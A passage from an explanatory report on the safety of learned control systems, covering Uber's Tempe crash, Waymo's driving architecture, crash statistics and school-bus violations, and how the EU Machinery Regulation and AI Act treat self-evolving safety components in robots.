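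The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor supervision and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. A camera faced the driver's seat, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

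When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it again put two people in each car and added a camera system that chimed when the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds. It also reduced the top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which gives the software or a person more time to correct an error.

### Waymo's fast and slow networks

Waymo's taxis have no operator behind the wheel, so the car has to handle emergencies alone. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a controller with three main learned parts.

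The fast part, a sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, radar and lidar (laser rangefinder) data over time. It outputs a list of objects, information about what they are, and embeddings, which are arrays of numbers like the encoded states in Meta's robot arm. The slow part, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes that need more general knowledge. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane is physically clear, the slow part can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

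A third network, the world decoder, uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car. A Waymo presentation lists objects, embeddings, semantic information, written rationales and text tokens among the data these networks exchange. An engineer can therefore read only some of this data.

This arrangement should make the car less sensitive than Uber's was to changes in how an object is classified, because the embeddings can still contain evidence that the object is moving sideways. However, Waymo's description includes no test of this, and nobody can confirm it by reading the networks' weights.

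The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" networks to imitate them. It tests each new version in simulation and releases it only after a safety review. A learned critic also searches driving records for mistakes, which, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), keeps the driving software from "grading its own homework". But the critic derives from the same foundation model as the driver and the simulator, so if that model misinterprets a particular signal on a school bus, the critic may well make the same error.

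### A safety check that is partly learned

Before the car follows a path, a separate validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws. In its 2026 account, Waymo calls this layer a hard backstop, but also says it is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The layer is therefore more than a short, hand-written program like the check on an arm's hand position.

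Some checks on a self-driving car's path need no learning. A program can use the car's speed and an obstacle's position to calculate whether the path leaves room to stop. But whether the path is legal may depend on whether a bus ahead has its red lights flashing, and a person or a system has to recognise the lights first.

Waymo says the same foundation model supplies the objects, road layout and other signals used for validation. Like the monitors in the previous case, the validation layer can therefore approve a bad path if the description of the scene it receives is wrong.

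### What remote staff can decide

A car can send a remote worker a question about an unclear scene. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car sent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan. The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

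The agent's answer apparently determined how the car interpreted the scene, and the car then chose and carried out the movement. Remote staff can also give simple directions. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, later that month, an agent called the emergency services and then directed the car to the kerb. Neither account describes an agent steering or braking remotely. A person in another state could hardly have prevented the Santa Monica collision, since at 17 mph the car covered 7.6 metres a second.

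The validation layer also failed to catch the Austin error. It may have accepted the agent's answer, used the same wrong reading of the lights, or not checked this traffic law in that situation. A human in the loop improves the decision only if the person sees the scene clearly and answers correctly, and the software can handle an answer that conflicts with its camera data.

### Crash rates over 271 million miles

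By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. In its safety data, Waymo compares those miles with human driving in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
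| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that US law requires of driverless-car operators, and its data on human drivers from police records and mileage estimates. It leaves out freeways. It also gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of a city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

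It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The figure for serious injuries is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. A count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average of up to about 9 over the same distance. Even at 9, the rate would be roughly 85% below the benchmark, so the improvement is large, but "95%" is more precise than the data allow.

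Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for everything. The benchmark does not account for the time of day, and none of these cities has much snow. It also covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with careful drivers. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the underlying data and has put its methods through peer review.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* likewise reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Austin was the exception, where Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human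 drivers. The IIHS study ended with 2024, while Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results can be right because the two studies count different crashes over different periods.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. NHTSA estimated in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that 2,000 vehicles used the software involved.

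By 20 November, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations. The district's lawyer said that in one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA wrote to the company to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), and the district later said that Waymo had refused.

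Waymo filed a recall on 10 December that involved a software update rather than a return of the cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a car that had stopped, or was stopping, for a bus could set off again before the bus switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB. The defect was in software released from 20 August 2025 until a new version came out on 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*.

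The cars often seem to have detected the bus correctly but then chosen the wrong time to leave. That would be a different kind of error from Uber's, and better object detection alone would not fix it.

The problem continued after the update. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January 2026 Austin's count had reached 23 and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations. A wrong answer from the remote agent also contributed to the 12 January incident, and the recall could not have prevented that. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month.

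In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said every affected car had the fix. This seems inconsistent with Austin's count, which had already reached 19 by 20 November, so NHTSA is probably including later incidents or other places. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency also wants to establish what caused the failures after the update.

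Waymo says it has received no citations for this since March 2026. Austin alone recorded four to five violations a month in the first half of the school year. At that rate, there would have been at least 20 more in the school months since March, so if there were actually none, that would be strong evidence that later changes worked. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera records it and the authorities act, so some violations may have gone uncited.

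### How a low average can hide a repeated error

Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that none of the school-bus incidents under investigation in January involved a collision. The incidents therefore did not add to Waymo's crash rate, which includes a failure to stop for a school bus only if it leads to a collision.

Even a statistic that counted every dangerous error could hide the problem. Let human drivers have an error rate of 1. If a fraction s of a car's miles involves stopped school buses, its overall rate is

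R = (1 − s)·r_other + s·r_bus

Suppose the car makes one-fifth as many errors per mile as people on ordinary roads but ten times as many near buses, and one mile in a thousand is driven near a bus. Its overall error rate relative to people's is then R = 0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 10, or about 0.21. That is a 79% improvement on average, despite the tenfold increase in errors near buses, where children are crossing.

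Cars with the same software also tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. By contrast, if one human driver misunderstands the law on school buses, thousands of others still stop. A fleet's shared mistake is somewhat predictable once people have noticed it, and a good update can remove it from every car, but until then it can happen again.

Waymo claims that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do, and it may be right. Six vehicles passed the bus in the 12 January incident, and only one was Waymo's. Waymo also says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. If they encountered 2,000 a week for 22 weeks, the 32 recorded violations would be about one in 1,400 encounters. But the encounters are national, and the 32 violations come from cameras and records in only two cities, so the true rate could be much higher. Bus camera footage could settle the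 question if it were used to count how many Waymo cars and how many human drivers stopped at the same places.

Other failures also occurred in particular situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic. Stopping is usually a good backup when one car cannot determine how to proceed, but it works less well when many cars stop at once.

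The Santa Monica collision is harder to judge. The child ran out from behind a stopped vehicle, and Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, causing minor injuries. Using a model, Waymo estimates that an attentive human would have hit her at 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14, so if the model is right, the impact was much less severe than it would have been with a human driver. But the comparison assumes that the human was also going 17 mph, and a careful driver who saw children outside a school might already have been going slower. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the collision (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026), and Blad reports that it covers how the cars are meant to behave near schools at the start and end of the day.

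### The dispute over end-to-end driving

In pure end-to-end driving, one network takes in sensor data and outputs steering and speed commands. Tesla and the British company Wayve are the best-known advocates of learning the whole driving task from data. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, argues for keeping explicit structure and safety rules.

Supporters of end-to-end learning argue that engineers lose information whenever they divide the task by hand. The Tempe crash is good evidence for this. The radar and lidar had tracked a moving object for seconds, but the predictor needed both a label and a history of the object's movement, and the system discarded the history each time it changed the label. A network trained on the whole task might have learned to brake for a large object moving sideways, whatever its label.

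End-to-end developers also argue that hand-written code becomes unmanageable as exceptions accumulate. In its release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, Tesla claimed that a single network had replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ for city streets. Wayve argues that a network with enough varied experience can drive in new cities without a detailed map of each one. Waymo accepts part of this case. It has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, and it backpropagates errors through the whole system, as end-to-end developers do. It still uses detailed maps, and its networks still pass each other information about objects in a form people can read.

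Mobileye's case rests on rules that an engineer can check without understanding the network. In 2017 its researchers proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which includes a formula for the smallest safe gap behind another car:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v is the following car's speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration during that time, and b its guaranteed minimum braking. The car in front has speed v_f and maximum braking b_f. If both cars are moving at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and b_f = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 29 metres. A monitor can enforce this gap regardless of which network proposed the path.

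In Tempe, however, even a perfect rule about safe distances would not have made the car respond to the woman while the software predicted that she would stay in another lane.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, makes a broader objection in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate." Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, since a shortcut would help its newer rivals catch up. The objection is still fair, although Waymo's validation layer is also partly learned and could make errors.

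Dividing driving software into readable parts helps after an accident. Investigators could reconstruct Uber's errors because the software had recorded a class and a predicted path at each moment, and Uber could then change the rules that failed. But readable parts don't guarantee a quick repair. Waymo's software has them, and its cars still passed stopped buses after the November update. Displaying objects also doesn't prove that they influence the driving. Xie and colleagues' robot arm completed just as many tasks when they erased the targets from its visible plan, and an end-to-end car could likewise draw a pedestrian on a screen without using that drawing to steer.

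Waymo's crash record is strong evidence for its complete system, but it cannot show how much the structure contributes, because the cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps and a carefully chosen service area. Miles driven by an end-to-end car with a person supervising are weaker evidence still, because the person prevents some crashes. A fair test would require running both designs on the same cars and roads with nobody at the wheel, and counting errors at school buses, floods and failed traffic lights separately from crashes per mile.

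## European safety law for machines that learn

US regulators began investigating Waymo's school bus violations when its cars were already carrying passengers. For most other machines sold in Europe, the manufacturer must show that a machine is safe before selling it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets the rules. Under it, a learned component that protects people can face a stricter check than one that only helps the machine do its job.

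The regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. (The version printed in 2023 gave 14 January, which the EU later corrected.) It covers factory arms, warehouse vehicles, and walking robots and humanoids used at work. It exempts military machines, most aircraft and road vehicles, which have their own approval rules, and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. It covers a Spot that inspects a factory, but would not cover the X-62A or a Waymo taxi.

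### Who checks the machine

Every manufacturer has to assess the machine's risks, reduce them, document the design and sign a declaration of conformity before attaching the CE mark. For most machines, nobody outside the company checks this work before the sale. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts.

| Product | Example | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Not in Annex I | Most robots | The manufacturer |
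| Annex I, Part B | A laser scanner that detects people | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I, Part A | A safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning | Always a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the EU accepts as a way to meet the law's requirements.

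The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories in Part A. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover learned safety components sold separately and machines with a learned safety system built in. For a machine with a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole robot. If a robot maker buys a detector that has already passed such an assessment, the robot doesn't need another assessment just because it contains the detector.

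A component's category therefore depends on whether it performs a safety function. The European Union defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk.

### Two warehouse robots

Suppose a company builds a robot that carries boxes through a warehouse at 1.5 metres per second. A neural network, trained to shorten delivery times, chooses the route. A laser scanner monitors the floor ahead, and a conventional, certified logic unit applies the brakes when anything enters a set zone. With a response time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot stops within about 1.3 metres, whichever route the network chooses.

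If the route network fails, the boxes arrive late, but the protection still works. The network performs no safety function, so it doesn't bring the robot into Part A. The scanner and the logic unit belong to Part B, but the company can buy both from suppliers that have already had them assessed. It can then assess the finished robot itself.

Suppose the company replaces the scanner with a camera and a network that recognises people. The robot no longer brakes for stray cardboard, which saves time. But if the network misses a person, the brakes receive no command. The network therefore performs a safety function, and if it counts as self-evolving, it belongs to Part A and a notified body has to assess it.

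The camera robot's safety is much harder to demonstrate, though the robot isn't necessarily more dangerous. Its network might recognise a person lying on the floor below the scanner's beam. But while an engineer can calculate the scanner's zone from the robot's speed, braking and response time, they have to measure the network's error rate in tests. To claim with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one person in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 separate encounters in similar conditions without a miss.

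The company can avoid most of this work by using both sensors. The scanner triggers the stop, and the learned detector slows the robot earlier to give people more room. As long as the robot is safe enough without the detector, the detector performs no safety function. The X-62A's safety trips work in much the same way. The regulation gives manufacturers a commercial reason to use this arrangement.

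The category can change without any change to the network. Suppose the warehouse has an open loading dock with a drop that the scanner can't detect. If the company relies on the route network to keep the robot away from the edge, the network becomes a protective measure and may belong to Part A.

### Limits, records and corrections

Some of the safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation apply to the control system of any autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour, even if the learned part performs no safety function.

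The control system must not let the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space". Ordinary code can enforce a movement space, as with Meta's arm, but a task is harder to limit. A humanoid that accepts any spoken request might have "household chores" as its defined task, which excludes very little compared with "carry boxes between these shelves".

Software-based safety systems must also be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer has to provide for keeping the data for one year. Authorities can request these data to check whether the machine complies. If the camera robot's detector makes ten decisions a second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, it makes 72 million decisions in a year. Storing 1 kilobyte for each takes 72 gigabytes, but storing a 200-kilobyte image for each takes over 14 terabytes. The regulation doesn't specify which data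 to keep, and a manufacturer may prefer to store only the outputs, but an investigator who finds "no person" in the log needs the image to tell whether that was right.

The recording duty covers only safety systems. If the scanner robot injures someone, the log should record when the scanner triggered the brakes, but it may not record why the route network sent the robot down that aisle. A separate five-year log covers interventions and the versions of safety software installed after the sale, so an investigator can tell which version of a safety network was running.

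European Union law requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. It also prohibits both operators and the machine itself from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot that keeps learning, as NIST's did, would therefore need limits that its own learning can't change.

Retraining can also change who is legally responsible. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover planned software updates. If a customer makes an unplanned change that increases a risk and requires new guards or protective devices, the customer may take on the manufacturer's duties and need a new assessment. This could happen to a factory that retrains a robot on its own recordings, although most retraining probably won't require new guards.

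Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. This helps operators only if the robot follows the plan it displays, which Xie and colleagues' first robot arm did not do.

The regulation allows a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine only to start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see its movement and working area. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders. A mistaken answer like the one Waymo's remote agent gave in Austin should therefore not be able to switch off a protective stop.

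### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen network?

The company will probably train the camera robot's detector, freeze its weights and then sell it. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a detector with frozen weights belongs to Part A.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours excluding a frozen network, because it doesn't change itself. Annex III refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards from the intended evolution of its behaviour during its lifecycle, which suggests changes after the sale. The recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose, also exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving".

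But that exemption also requires the software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programmed the detector's weights in the usual sense. The recitals justify outside assessment by characteristics such as dependence on data and opacity, which remain when a network is frozen. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, takes this broader view, arguing that the evolution happened during training and appears in operation, so most machine-learning components will probably face the stricter requirements.

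The broader reading fits the law's purpose better, because a frozen detector can miss a person in an unfamiliar coat just as one that is still learning can. But test results stay valid longer for a frozen network, so the law could reasonably treat frozen networks more leniently once there is an accepted way to test them.

Guidance from the European Commission could settle the question for most manufacturers, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Standards bodies have so far worked more on the engineering than on the legal term. ISO and IEC's 2024 technical report, TR 5469, distinguishes AI used inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. The two warehouse robots differ in this way, but the distinction doesn't determine whether a frozen detector is self-evolving.

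The dispute matters most for detectors that robot makers build for their own machines. A detector sold separately would fall under Part B even on the narrow reading, because Part B lists devices that detect people. Its manufacturer could avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet. A detector that a company builds into its own robot is not sold separately, so on the narrow reading the company could probably assess it without a notified body.

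### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, classifies an AI system in a machine as high-risk if the system is a safety component or the machine itself, and if a third party is legally required to assess the product. The camera robot's detector would be high-risk if it belongs to Part A, but the scanner robot's route network would not be.

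Until 2026, the maker of a high-risk AI system in a machine faced the detailed requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so most of that Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to machines directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

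The Commission has to carry over several requirements, including human oversight. Under the AI Act, people must be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, override its output and stop it. For machinery, this duty will take effect only through the Commission's additions. If these arrive at the deadline, the Machinery Regulation will apply without them for about 18 months. During that time, manufacturers will still have to provide stop controls, and the rules on correction and remote supervision will apply, but these requirements don't clearly require that an operator understand what a learned detector can miss.

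The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. The camera robot's detector therefore still counts, even if a company calls it a comfort feature. The route network on the scanner robot should stay outside the definition, as long as the scanner actually prevents the harm.

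The meaning of "self-evolving" also affects whether the AI Act classifies a detector as high-risk. A frozen, built-in detector isn't high-risk under the Act if it falls outside Part A and no other rule requires a third-party assessment. The manufacturer would then avoid both that assessment and the new oversight requirements.

### Standards for industrial robots and humanoids

Harmonised standards normally provide the detail that the regulation leaves out. ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision adds limits on force and pressure for robots that touch people, which used to be in a separate document. It also makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and covers cybersecurity. Engineers can apply the force and pressure limits to learned controllers too.

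A stop that suits a factory arm can make a humanoid fall over. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively balance on legs or wheels.

Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements first. A humanoid could therefore kneel before its motors lose power. But if a neural network controls the kneeling, as System 0 might in Figure's Helix 02, the network performs a safety function. The maker of such a humanoid can't keep learned components out of the safety function as easily as the maker of a warehouse robot can. A hand-written kneeling routine would help, if it worked from every posture.

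Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards are adapting too slowly to keep up with the technology. Meanwhile, Rachman and colleagues put humanoid shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026.

### Objections from manufacturers and safety engineers

Manufacturers' most successful objection was that two laws regulated the same machine. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026), Germany, Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML lobbied hard for the change, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz pushed for it personally. EUROGIP says that the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

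A manufacturer could also fairly object that the regulation singles out a technique instead of measuring performance. A learned detector that misses one person in 100,000 may need a notified body, while a hand-written one that misses one in 1,000 may not. However, the Commission can move learned safety functions to Part B once good tests exist. A seriously risky category belongs in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are missing or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain.

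Updates are also a problem, since a company that retrains every week can't wait for a new assessment each time. This again favors the scanner robot, because its maker can update the route network without changing the assessed safety parts. The maker of the camera robot has to choose between improving the detector often and keeping its assessment valid.

Safety engineers have reason to doubt how much a notified body can establish without an agreed test. Writing a property for camera images is as hard for an outside assessor as for the manufacturer, and two assessors might demand different evidence. Before the Omnibus passed, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology, which leaves a lot to judgment. An outside assessor can still ask for the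 failures and the number of attempts, which robot companies often leave out of their announcements.

Engineers may also worry about learned parts that nobody outside the manufacturer has to assess. Suppose the scanner robot's route network learns to send it down the corridor past the canteen because that way is fastest, and someone steps out 0.8 metres ahead. The scanner and brakes work as designed, but the robot needs 1.3 metres to stop and hits the person at about 1 metre per second. A different route would have made this less likely. The manufacturer has to consider such interactions in its risk assessment, but for this robot it can approve the assessment itself.
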